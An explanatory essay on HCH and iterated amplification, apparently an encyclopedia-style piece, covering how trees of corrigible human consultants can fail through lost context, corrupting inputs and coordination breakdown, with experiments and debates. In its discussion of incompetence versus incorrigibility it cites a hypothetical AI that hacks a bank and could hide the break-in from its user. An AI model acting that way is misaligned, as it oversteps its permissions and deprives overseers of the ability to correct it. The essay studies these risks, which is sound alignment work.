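# How trees of time-limited human consultants can fail from within

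## How a tree of consulted humans works

Humans Consulting HCH, usually shortened to HCH, is a thought experiment in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want. In it, a person has a fixed time to answer a question, anything from a few minutes to a day, and can pass parts of the question to copies of themselves. Each copy gets the same amount of time and can consult more copies, so the people form a tree. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano first described HCH in January 2016. It has since served as the ideal behind iterated amplification, a training scheme in which a model learns to imitate such a tree. Part of the debate about that scheme is whether the tree is worth imitating at all, since it might give bad or dangerous answers even if every copy is exact and means well.

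Training a model requires some way to tell good outputs from bad. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a picture, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can take in enough of the problem to judge the result. Developers then often use a proxy they can measure, and a system that optimises strongly for the proxy may game it. For instance, a system trained to maximise reported user satisfaction may learn to deceive users into thinking things are going well. If many people working on small pieces of the problem could together judge the result properly, developers could use their combined judgment instead of the proxy.

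### Hugh and his copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name is also recursive, because HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A node is one copy of Hugh with one question and a fixed amount of time. A subquestion is a question that a node passes on, and the node that asks it is the parent. The root is the node that receives the user's original question.

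Rafael Harth, commenting under Christiano's post, noted that this defines a family of trees that vary in which human is used and how long each one gets. A node's clock also has to stop while it waits for answers. Otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the root's few minutes, and there would be little reason to delegate questions.

Ought, an organisation that planned experiments on this kind of delegation, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" as an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, and gives each person 15 minutes. The root might ask three subquestions: 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. Suppose the node with the first subquestion still finds it awkward and asks another copy for 3 × 5019. That copy replies with 15,057, without knowing that the original question was about 351. Its parent adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The other two nodes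 return 250,950 and 5,019, and the root adds the three numbers to get 1,761,669.

Harder questions are handled the same way. In a comment on Christiano's post, Vaniver described how Hugh might work on a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it directly, but he sees that three lemmas would be enough, so he sends each one to a separate copy. The copy working on the first lemma may need three smaller lemmas. Eventually, a copy gets a statement it can prove directly and sends the proof to its parent. The parent receives some mix of proofs, disproofs and reports of failure, then either writes a conclusion or asks for more. Because each copy communicates only with its parent and the copies it consults, the same useful lemma could be proved thousands of times in different parts of the tree without anyone noticing.

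Vaniver was answering another commenter, Richard_Kennaway, who asked where the process stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect copy of Hugh does so too, and nobody ever does any work. This happens if Hugh passes questions on unchanged. The tree makes progress only if Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into subquestions that are each in some sense smaller than the question they came from.

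Christiano agreed in the same thread that if the questions don't shrink towards a base case, more than one pattern of answers fits the definition, and he would not count on a training method to find a good one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly argues that, in theory, only one solution exists if every subquestion strictly reduces the original, with no loops or endless deferral. But people may not always manage strict reductions, and real training goes only to a finite depth. Several solutions could then be possible, and the tendencies of the earliest models might determine which one the process reaches.

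If each node above the bottom level asks ten subquestions and the tree runs six levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 nodes. At 15 minutes each, they use about 278,000 hours, or about 139 working years of 2,000 hours. Ninety per cent of the nodes are on the bottom level and consult nobody. Any path from the root to the bottom passes through seven people, who between them think for an hour and three quarters.

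Nobody knows what such a tree could do. When the commenter cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day per person (about 1.1 billion nodes, or three million years of thought), Christiano put its ability "in the ballpark" of starting without calculus and arriving at general relativity. He added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it was also less optimistic, pointing out that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

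### From the tree to a trained model

Iterated amplification is a way to approximate a tree like this, since nobody can run one with exact copies of a person. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, a human works with a model that at first answers at random, so the human answers easy questions alone and the model learns to copy those answers. Once it can do that, the human splits slightly harder questions into pieces, sends them to several copies of the model and combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from this better model. Each round adds roughly one more level to the tree. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human, although it contains no tree and may reach its answers by quite different steps. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building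 safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the fixed point of this process, where another round would change nothing. Training would reach that point only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems in place of a person, so the researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether humans can break up interesting real-world problems.

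A model could imitate the tree badly or pick up a goal of its own during training. Hubinger treats that as a separate problem from whether the tree is a good thing to imitate. The arguments about failure from within concern what the tree would do if the model imitated it perfectly.

Whether the tree's answer can be wrong depends on what HCH is for. Christiano offered it as the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment". If HCH defines good judgment, the tree's answer is right by definition, however the tree arrived at it. If HCH is only a target for training, a bad answer is an ordinary defect, and designers can change the person, the instructions or the shape of the tree until it goes away.

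### What passes between nodes

In the basic version of the tree, sometimes called weak HCH, nodes exchange only questions and answers. A node is finished once it replies, so a parent who finds the reply unclear has to ask a new question of a new copy, who knows nothing of the earlier exchange.

The "strong" version lifts that restriction. In Ought's description, a node receives a reference to the copy it consulted and can use it to send follow-up messages. It can also send the reference to a third node, which can then consult that copy too. The scheme fits real people poorly, because nobody can save a worker's state of mind and restart it later. Ought's workaround is to have a different worker read the first one's notes and carry on from there, which loses whatever the first worker knew but didn't write down.

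The strong version is much more powerful in theory than the plain tree. According to *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, amplification with the plain tree can reach the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, while the strong version can reach every problem that an algorithm can settle. Both results concern ideal limits, so we can't infer much from them about what a million tired people could do in 15 minutes each. In the plain tree, a node receives text only from its parent and the copies it consulted. The direct references in the strong version also let text reach a node by routes that its parent never saw.

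Designers must also choose how much each person reads. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, found two pictures of the human in Christiano's writing. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day, accepts any request in ordinary language, and reads as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed set, small enough for the designers to check for dangerous ones, and passes anything larger along unread. In principle, a list of the low-bandwidth overseer's responses to every permitted input could replace the person. Saunders thought Christiano's plan relied on the low-bandwidth version, and worried that people might picture the high-bandwidth one, find it plausible, and then count Christiano's confidence as further support for it.

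### From good nodes to a good tree

The case for trusting the tree depends on corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses the word very broadly, to describe an AI system that helps its user find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of their resources. *Universality and security amplification* says that being corrigible in a conversation means cooperating with the other person by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. Christiano would expect many copies of himself working on a problem together to each make an honest effort to help the group and to help it notice its errors.

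Set out in steps, the hoped-for inference is this:

1. Each node is corrigible.
2. Each node treats its parent's request in good faith, and returns whatever answer would help the parent most.
3. So the tree as a whole is corrigible towards the user who asked the original question.

The argument that the tree stays corrigible has the form of a proof by induction. A node at the bottom consults nobody, so its answer is the honest work of a cooperative person. A node one level up receives only such answers and combines them honestly, and so on up to the root. Christiano hopes to preserve corrigibility as an "inductive invariant" while the system grows. He thinks the steps needn't be perfect, because corrigibility tends to repair itself. An agent that only roughly knows what its user wants still knows that the user would like the rough version improved. He compares the result to walking along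 the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm. He also called the argument "not at all formal", and the picture remains in dispute. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats it as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find its problems and fix them.

Taken literally, the first premise is false for a tree of any size. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The tree of 1,111,111 nodes uses about 35,000 eight-hour days, so at that rate it would have roughly a 3.5 per cent chance of containing such a node. He thinks this kind of failure is manageable because it is random and will rarely happen twice in a large group, so the other copies can outweigh the bad one. He is more worried about inputs that make a node stop cooperating, which he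 calls attacks. If ten copies of the same person read the same clever argument for sabotage, it will persuade all of them, so adding more copies doesn't help.

The step to the conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because the premises are about a node being corrigible towards its parent, another copy with 15 minutes and a fragment of the problem, while the conclusion is about the whole tree being corrigible towards the user, whom almost none of the nodes hear from. Christiano himself accepts that a group of corrigible members need not be corrigible. Ought raises a similar worry that a failure in a large tree may go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole, even if every person acts sensibly on what they can see.

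The inference can fail in three ways. A parent's question can leave out some of what the parent knew, and a willing copy then answers it as written. A question or an answer can corrupt the node that reads it, whether or not anyone designed it to. The nodes can also jointly carry out a dangerous computation that none of them intends, with each doing one innocent step.

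## Translating a sentence that no one reads whole

Splitting a question can lose part of its meaning even when every copy answers its own piece honestly and correctly. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, argued this in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), using the example of translation. Someone fluent in French and English can translate a French sentence well, but they couldn't write down most of what they know about French. They learned it from thousands of sentences in context, and they can use it only by reading another sentence. Wei Dai compares this knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a large neural network, which are useful only when the network receives the kind of input it learned from. If a tree translates a sentence in small pieces, nobody in it gets that kind of input.

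If no copy may read more than two words, translating the French sentence *Mon grand-père a cassé sa pipe* takes three copies. One gets *mon grand-père*, another *a cassé* and the third *sa pipe*. They correctly return "my grandfather", "broke" and "his pipe". The root joins the answers without reading them, and the user receives "My grandfather broke his pipe." But *casser sa pipe* is also an informal expression for dying, like "kick the bucket". In a letter about a funeral, the sentence means that the grandfather is dead. Every copy speaks French and would have understood this from the letter, but none of them read it. The English sentence looks fine, so nobody has a reason to check it.

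Two words is a realistic limit if designers want to keep dangerous inputs away from the nodes. Christiano guessed that a node would probably be safe if it could only ever receive one of about 100 million inputs, and probably unsafe with 10³⁰. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders converts that range into two to seven words if the words can be any combination from a vocabulary of 10,000. The range is 10 to 38 words for ordinary English, which is more predictable and so carries less information per word. At the upper end, one copy could read the whole sentence about the grandfather and see that it has two meanings, but it still wouldn't know whether the letter was about a funeral or a broken pipe.

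### Understanding the user

Wei Dai used translation as an analogy for his worry about how a node handles requests. Before a node can split up a request, it has to work out what the request means, what would actually help the person who made it, and how to go about it. Wei Dai thinks people do all of this with knowledge they can't state. By his own description, when he tries to be corrigible, he builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses it to interpret the request, then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. But he can't explain how he builds the picture or strikes the balance.

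If he is right, then a copy with a fragment of a request can't fully use its own sense of what is helpful, and will tend to do what the fragment literally says. This is also hard to notice, because spotting ambiguity is part of the skill that is lost. A beginner in a language often sees one meaning of a sentence and carries on without realising there is another. So letting nodes ask for missing context would help only when somebody realises it is missing.

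The commenter zhukeepa described a socially awkward friend who went on dates with slips of paper containing clever replies, and read from them when he was stuck. Telling him to stop was easy, but it was much harder to explain what was wrong in a way that would let him avoid the next mistake of the same kind. Likewise, zhukeepa expected a person's judgment to get badly distorted if it had to pass through many well-meaning assistants who didn't share it. Christiano replied that such examples are good evidence that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but don't show that an AI system needs the same knowledge to be safe.

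### Asking someone outside the tree

Christiano accepts that the tree will lose some skills. In a passage Wei Dai quotes, he proposes to "go on breaking tasks down anyway", even though this in effect replaces the person with "an impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. After enough splitting, the tree may not know any French. He hopes it could still learn to use outside sources well, including human experts. For French, those might be a dictionary, a collection of translated sentences, or a human translator. The trained system could then store what it learned and use it on later sentences.

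Wei Dai raised two problems with this. First, if the small nodes do little beyond following literal instructions, it isn't clear why the learning should go through them, since developers could train a model on the outside material directly. Second, the outside translator is also a person who can be corrupted. If the tree sends the translator whole documents, one of them might corrupt the translator, and the tree would then learn from a corrupted teacher. If it sends two words at a time, the translator can't translate them any better than the copy that got *sa pipe*. The same dilemma applies if the tree tries to learn from outsiders what it means to be helpful or to keep a user in control.

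The dilemma assumes that only small inputs are safe. When a commenter questioned this, Christiano replied that there are many reasons to think an input is safe, and that simplicity was only the one he had suggested using. For instance, thousands of people have read a long chapter of a popular French novel without coming to harm. So the tree might be able to show a translator long passages. Someone would then have to judge which sources are safe, which is a new problem for each kind of source.

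Christiano (2018), in *Prize for probable problems*, offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In the comments, he said that copying human expertise, or even delegating to a human, raises problems that may not all have clean answers. For translators, designers would have to reason about human psychology. But he was looking for safe substitutes for particular training methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He regarded the risks of learning from human experts as a separate problem, which developers would have to deal with if they also wanted their system to learn that way.

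A commenter asked whether this was "cheating", since competitors could learn from whole sentences and end up with better translators. The commenter argued that iterated amplification could be aligned if it split tasks finely, or match the best systems if it didn't split them, but couldn't do both. Christiano's position is consistent, but it makes the scheme much less useful. Language models start by imitating human text, so a method that offers no guarantees about skills learned from people leaves out much of what these models can do.

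The gap goes well beyond translation. Another commenter asked whether a tree could have the kind of sudden insight that comes after someone has thought about a problem for hours or years. People usually can't say how they arrived at such an idea, so they can't split the work up for others. Christiano agreed that this was the same case as translation. His list of possible dealbreakers begins with parts of human thinking that are too big to learn safely from a person and that nobody can safely break up. He gave half of the prize money to Wei Dai's post and the discussion around it.

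### Training the nodes in advance

Saunders pointed out that although each person in the tree has little time, the people who prepare them can take as long as they like. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, he suggested they write an "overseer's manual" with a checklist for behaving corrigibly, based on long thought about how requests go wrong when split. They could also test each person with trick questions before letting them join the tree. Catching an ambiguity would then depend on whether a community of AI researchers with a long time to think could train someone with 15 minutes, and that person's assistants, to find it, rather than on whether that person happens to spot it.

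This might work for the grandfather's pipe. The manual could tell each copy to check whether its words belong to a common idiom, and someone could look up *casser sa pipe* in a dictionary. Wei Dai was more concerned about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thought a manual for modelling a user and catching errors in the model, a few words at a time, would be as hard to write as a computer program to do the same thing. The copies couldn't use their natural feel for other people. They would be "human transistors" carrying out someone else's algorithm, which might as well run on a computer.

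Christiano gave two reasons to use iterated amplification anyway. An algorithm might give the right answers but take far too long to run, and the training scheme could turn it into a fast model. Also, a person who reads only a small input can still respond in far more ways than any program someone could write by hand. He thought speed was the more important reason. This concedes quite a lot to Wei Dai, because that reason applies just as well with no people in the tree. Christiano gave about even odds that iterated amplification, if it works at all, will work by approximating an explicit algorithm of this kind.

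Saunders tried to give an example of what a person would add. Someone could tell a copy to take one word in a sentence, list its possible meanings, and ask other copies about the sentence under each meaning. In a world without dictionaries, explaining this to a person would take much less effort than compiling a dictionary. Wei Dai wasn't satisfied, since we do have dictionaries. Another reply in the thread gave a more exact account of what gets lost. A copy understands the word it sees and can think of contexts that would make it ambiguous, but it can't find out whether any of them is the real one, so its answer will be the same whatever the rest of the text is.

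So "human transistors" is an exaggeration, because someone who reads *sa pipe* uses what they know about French. But the term fairly describes how little they can contribute when the meaning depends on the rest of the letter.

### A sentence about undisciplined children

Wei Dai also said that the only way he knew for a tree to match the best machine translation was to have its people simulate a neural network, acting as "human neurons". Christiano thought that some copies could instead work out the meaning of the French text while others found English words for it. They would ask whether a phrase was an idiom, how people had used similar phrases recorded in a database, and whether a proposed meaning fit those uses.

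Wei Dai asked to see this done, and gave him a sentence of twenty words with a subtle ambiguity. It starts "Some of the undisciplined children in his class", and the rest is about being unable to sit still for more than a few seconds. Under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano sketched how a node would find its meaning:

1. The node goes through every way of cutting the sentence in two.
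2. For each cut, it asks other copies for the most plausible meanings of each half.
3. It then asks how each pair of meanings could combine, and how plausible the result would be.

The node can pass the halves and their meanings along without reading them, and each half goes through the same steps until only single words are left.

This takes a huge number of questions. A twenty-word sentence has 19 places to cut and only 210 different runs of consecutive words, but consultants in separate branches would ask about the same runs repeatedly. If every consultant followed the procedure in full, the tree would contain 3¹⁹ (about 1.16 billion) requests for the meaning of a run, plus all the questions about combining meanings.

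Christiano didn't mind the size of the tree, because the trained model never runs all of it. But the model has to learn to answer every kind of subquestion, and Wei Dai pointed out that this could be harder than learning to translate. In 2018, a model could learn translation from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew, no model could learn enough linguistics to rebuild the skill from its parts. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on the scheme.

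The procedure also nearly missed the ambiguity. Christiano's sketch found the reading in which the class contains some undisciplined children, some of whom couldn't sit still. In the other reading, as he described it, the undisciplined children tended not to be able to sit still. He said the tree would have to go "a lot deeper" to find this second meaning, and he wasn't sure it could without searching a very large database or deliberately looking for nearby meanings that a writer might have confused with the first. He also already knew that the sentence was ambiguous because Wei Dai had told him, and a node would have no such warning. The sketch was quick and covered only one sentence, but it supports Wei Dai's claim that a tree could settle on one meaning without anyone noticing the other.

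The user might then say the translation is wrong. One large branch of the tree may have estimated how likely the first meaning was, and another the second, and Wei Dai couldn't see how anyone would find the node that made the mistake. A programmer debugging translation software can use their own feel for the language to judge whether an intermediate result makes sense, but a copy that sees only a small piece can't. Saunders suggested starting from the correct answer and asking, at each node, how the answers below it would have to change. Training a neural network similarly involves tracing an error back through its layers. Christiano didn't expect to use this method. He would add the failure to a store of past experience and rely on whatever part of the system makes decisions from that store. Both he and Saunders admitted they weren't sure how the details would work.

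Christiano was more encouraged by a game about images, which *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes. Recognising a cat is another skill that people can't easily explain. In the game, two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports this with a smaller claim about two lines that meet at 60 degrees. If their disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a tree could classify images by working through the same claims in reverse, from pixels up to cats.

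But the debaters had seen the whole picture, so they knew it showed a cat before they looked for reasons, and they could see which lines were worth mentioning. The game is decent evidence that people can check an answer in small pieces once somebody has it. In the tree, no consultant would have seen the cat, and they would still have to find its ears, possibly by searching through a vast number of meaningless lines.

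### Incompetence and incorrigibility

Suppose a user asks an AI system to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without leaving a trace because it doesn't know that this is against the user's morals. Wei Dai gave this as an example of what could go wrong if a system can't learn much of what people know about each other. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, and that he wouldn't call the system incorrigible. It would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of keeping people informed. Christiano thinks designers have a much better chance of preventing a system from actively working against its user in these ways than of preventing every mistake it might make out of ignorance.

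He also thought that a competent system would probably avoid this mistake, and that even if it didn't, the mistake wouldn't stop the user from correcting the system. Recovery depends on the system telling the user what it did, since nobody else would detect the break-in.

Saunders and Christiano both wanted the approach to work, but they disagreed about which kind of failure the bank case was. Saunders thought it was a failure of intent, because the system relied too heavily on a rough idea of the user's morals and didn't ask any questions. To avoid this, the system would only need to know that acting on a rough idea of what someone wants can have bad results. It wouldn't need to know this user better. He contrasted this with a user who doesn't mind the hacking as long as they stay out of jail. If the system underestimated the police and that user was arrested, it would be a failure of competence.

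Christiano's distinction makes the goal easier to reach, but Wei Dai doubted that the result would be safe enough. He argued that a system that understands people worse than an ordinary person does would either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't think it would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, since understanding the user is only one of many things that affect the danger. He also believed that a well-meaning system would quite rarely make catastrophic mistakes, while zhukeepa expected such a system to make one by default. Neither had evidence that could settle this. If such mistakes are rare, a tree that misreads people, as in the translation example, is mostly a nuisance, but if they are common, it could be a disaster even though every node means well.

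During the discussion, Wei Dai realised that he had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and added a notice to the top of his post. He had assumed that a corrigible system must be reasonably good at helping. Christiano's essay on corrigibility had listed things like helping users make better decisions and clarify their preferences, which seemed to require understanding the user almost as well as a human would. Christiano explained that he meant helping to the best of the system's abilities, however limited they are. He added that even this wasn't exactly right and that he had no simple definition.

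With that correction, the translation example still shows how the tree could become bad at helping, but not that it would stop being corrigible in Christiano's sense. Christiano called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection". He hoped to start from a small set of skills that never leads to incorrigible behaviour. He didn't expect those initial skills to be good at understanding users or detecting ambiguity, but he hoped the tree would get better at both as it grew.

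But a node also has to recognise when a step would deceive the user or take away their control, and this too may require seeing the whole task. One commenter worried that an early version of the tree, working on small pieces, might approve certain actions that people would immediately see were deceptive, but admitted to having no good examples.

Wei Dai still counts these among the unsolved problems. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Wei Dai, 2025), published in November 2025, lists the problems in AI risk that he had tried to make clearer to other people, with separate entries for corrigibility and iterated amplification. The translation example has no entry of its own, but the list links to the 2018 post. When someone asked whether anyone had made progress on the problems, he replied in a comment there that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems with iterated amplification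 and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work".

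## Experiments with problems solved in short shifts

Wei Dai's translation example is a thought experiment, but researchers have also tried dividing work this way. Ought ran two studies with human volunteers between 2018 and 2020, and since 2025 several groups have run related ones with language models. Everyone doing the work was trying to help, the trees had a few levels at most, and the researchers usually had an answer key. The studies can therefore show whether people or models can divide a problem and still solve it, but not what happens when an input corrupts a node or how a tree of a million nodes behaves. They also leave open whether a tree would handle questions of value well, since those questions have no answer key.

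### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought asked programmers to solve mathematical problems in relay, an experiment Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One of the simpler ones was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The organisers thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, the first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then someone new to the problem took over for ten minutes, and so on until a player computed the right answer.

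The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, or about seven ten-minute turns per problem. More than five people worked on only 25 of the problems, so the other 15 got 50 minutes at most. A single programmer might have failed some of these problems too, so solving four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds.

The failure of the longest chain is harder to excuse. In that chain, 41 players worked for nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code handled the first digit of each number wrongly, and the last player finished without fixing it. Each new player had ten minutes to understand the problem, read a fairly large program and find the mistake.

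On another problem, the shared document became so messy that some players spent their turns tidying it. One player recalled in the comments that they would sometimes open ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spend the whole ten minutes reading them. They made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. But they added that people couldn't always find such a job, because fixing a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

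Some chains did work. On Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's progress and got the right answer. On A Scoop of Blancmange, players came within a hundred-millionth of the correct answer, but that still counts as a failure.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced. They hadn't made a rigorous comparison, and they thought players might improve with practice. When a commenter asked what the study showed about the larger question, Goldhaber replied that he couldn't conclude much because he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

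A relay also differs from a tree. Ought (2018) explained in a progress update that its software limited each person's time but didn't make anyone divide the problem. A relay player could read the original question and everything earlier players had written, which a person working at one node of a tree can't. Relay players had more context but also much more to read, so the study is better evidence about the difficulty of catching up than about the difficulty of working without context.

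### Film reviews in short quotations

Ought's next study did restrict what people could see, but it also gave them the easier job of checking an argument somebody else had written. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a whole Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that they thought was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim using smaller claims, each with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against it.

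The judges hadn't read the review, and each judgment covered one step of the argument. Some judges saw the main claim with the smaller claims under it, and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the smaller ones were. Others saw one of the smaller claims with up to 200 characters of quotations for it and 200 against, whereas a full review might run to 5,000 characters. The experiment limited how much text the judges saw, but not how long they could take. At least four people judged each step, and a claim was accepted only if every step in the tree passed.

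Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true, and collected 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the full trees, the researchers could judge 34 of the 49 claims correctly, or 69 per cent, by choosing a pass mark that kept false acceptances rare. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. The chosen pass mark accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only ten of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose it after seeing the data, and three other pass marks gave accuracies between 55 and 67 per cent.

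The researchers examined the nine false claims that judges accepted under a simpler rule. In eight cases, the judges hadn't noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. In another kind of failure, the evidence was misleading without its context. For example, one false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which could fit teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Elsewhere, the review mentions that one of them has graduated from college. As in the example of the grandfather's pipe, the evidence against the claim was scattered through the text, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation.

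Judges also often made the opposite mistake, rejecting 12 true claims under the same rule. In six of these cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. In one review, a paragraph about a woman's miserable day gives a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence in it is much evidence of the film's quality.

Ought expected bigger trees to help with such cases. It had compared the full trees with smaller ones, in which quotations supported the main claim directly. The smaller trees got 65 per cent right, and the difference was too small to show that the extra level helped. Several flaws in the study should also have made the task easier. Ought's own employees wrote the claims and the arguments, and picked claims that suited a tree of this size. But the judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and clearer instructions might have reduced that. Like the debaters in the game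 about the cat, the experts had seen all the material before they looked for evidence. The study doesn't test whether the people in a tree could have come up with the claims themselves.

### The comparison with bureaucracies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was much harsher about this line of work in a 2022 post he called an intentionally one-sided rant. A participant had told him that the relay notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official account. Goldhaber and Evans do report messy notes and repeated effort to catch up, but they don't report lone solvers, and they present Prize Strings as a case where players built on earlier work.

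Wentworth's case rests mainly on bureaucracies, not on the relay. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that we already know how bureaucracies perform. Supporters of HCH reply that its members all want to help. Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats do too, and their organisations are still incompetent because good coordination and clear ways of passing work between people are scarce. For example, a business owner who needs a contract doesn't know the law, and their lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract than the two of them would together. People have had good financial reasons to close this gap for centuries but haven't found a general way to do it.

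A commenter with experience of engineering teams gave a similar account. Ten people can design a better product than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and develop overlapping knowledge of the whole project. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and somebody has to know about both to see it. The commenter thought the project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it instead.

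Another commenter objected that large companies do things that individuals can't. Wentworth agreed that some problems divide well, such as those solved by assembly lines. But people in a large company can each do a large piece of the work, while HCH needs every piece to be small. He also argued that a tree meant to solve alignment would fail if it met even one subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial. That standard is reasonable for a tree that has to do the whole job, but too strict for one that only helps researchers with parts of it.

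Wei Dai doubts that HCH would work, but he didn't accept this argument against it. He pointed out that economists explain most of the inefficiency of firms by the different interests of the people in them. For instance, employees try to take credit for good results, but copies of one person who share a goal have much less reason to do so. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone did this, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thinks the main difficulty is finding out whose work helped, which is hard even when everybody is honest.

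A third participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. This saved a lot of argument, because nobody had to work out what an outing was worth to someone else. Wei Dai agreed that such information is hard for people to collect. But a tree has unlimited labour in theory, and he thought Wentworth still hadn't explained why unlimited labour and a shared goal wouldn't be enough.

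A commenter named Rohin pointed out that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) agents. That is far larger than any firm, and a group that size could use quite different strategies. Wentworth replied that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that hoping for sudden improvement at enormous sizes could justify almost any proposal. Rohin accepted that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group of people with 15 minutes each does at least slightly better than a smaller one. He was fairly confident that larger groups do, because small teams in the real world often beat individuals. Ought's comparison between smaller and larger arguments directly tested one such step on a tiny scale, but the result was unclear.

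Rohin's other main reply was that a firm has to train every employee, but developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and use it at every node. Wentworth accepted this point. He thought it should play a more central role in these proposals, and that testing it on humans should be a high priority. The relay players had no such procedure, and Rohin thought they might have done significantly better if they had agreed on one in advance.

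He had also predicted the poor result before anyone played. For one hard Project Euler problem, he expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long as he would need alone, or about 1,500 people working ten minutes each. If supporters expected untrained people to fail, the failure shouldn't change their minds much, but it does mean that their confidence isn't based on experiments with people.

Another reply was that each round of iterated amplification starts from a better model, so a tree that can't solve a problem in one round may solve it in a later one. This is true, but it depends on the condition that Rohin accepted, because the model improves only if the tree it learns from outperforms the model alone.

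### Failures in teams of AI agents

Teams of language models are a closer comparison than firms, because developers can fill every role with the same model and no member has a career to protect. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,600 records of such teams at work, from seven popular software frameworks, and identified 14 kinds of failure. They sorted these into faults in system design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results. They argued that better models alone won't prevent all of these failures, because a group of capable members can still fail badly if its structure is flawed.

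An earlier version of the work covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators found agents that ignored their assigned roles, repeated steps needlessly, forgot what had happened earlier, or approved faulty work. The researchers tried clearer roles and better coordination, but these weren't enough to solve the problems.

This gives Wentworth some support, since coordination broke down even without office politics. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also supports the comparison with people, describing failures in agent teams as often similar to those of human teams and sometimes more common. But a catalogue of failures doesn't show how often divided work fails, or whether one agent would have done better. The same is true of a newer catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures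 in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which by design covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Measuring how much dividing work helps or hurts requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without dividing the work.

### Models that call themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) made such a comparison for long inputs. Language models tend to perform worse as their input gets longer, and they can accept only a limited amount at once. In their design, the model receives only a short description of the input, such as its length and first few words, and writes code to look at parts of it. The code can also cut the input into pieces, send each piece to another model with a question, and store the answers. If the researchers allow more levels, those models can divide their pieces again.

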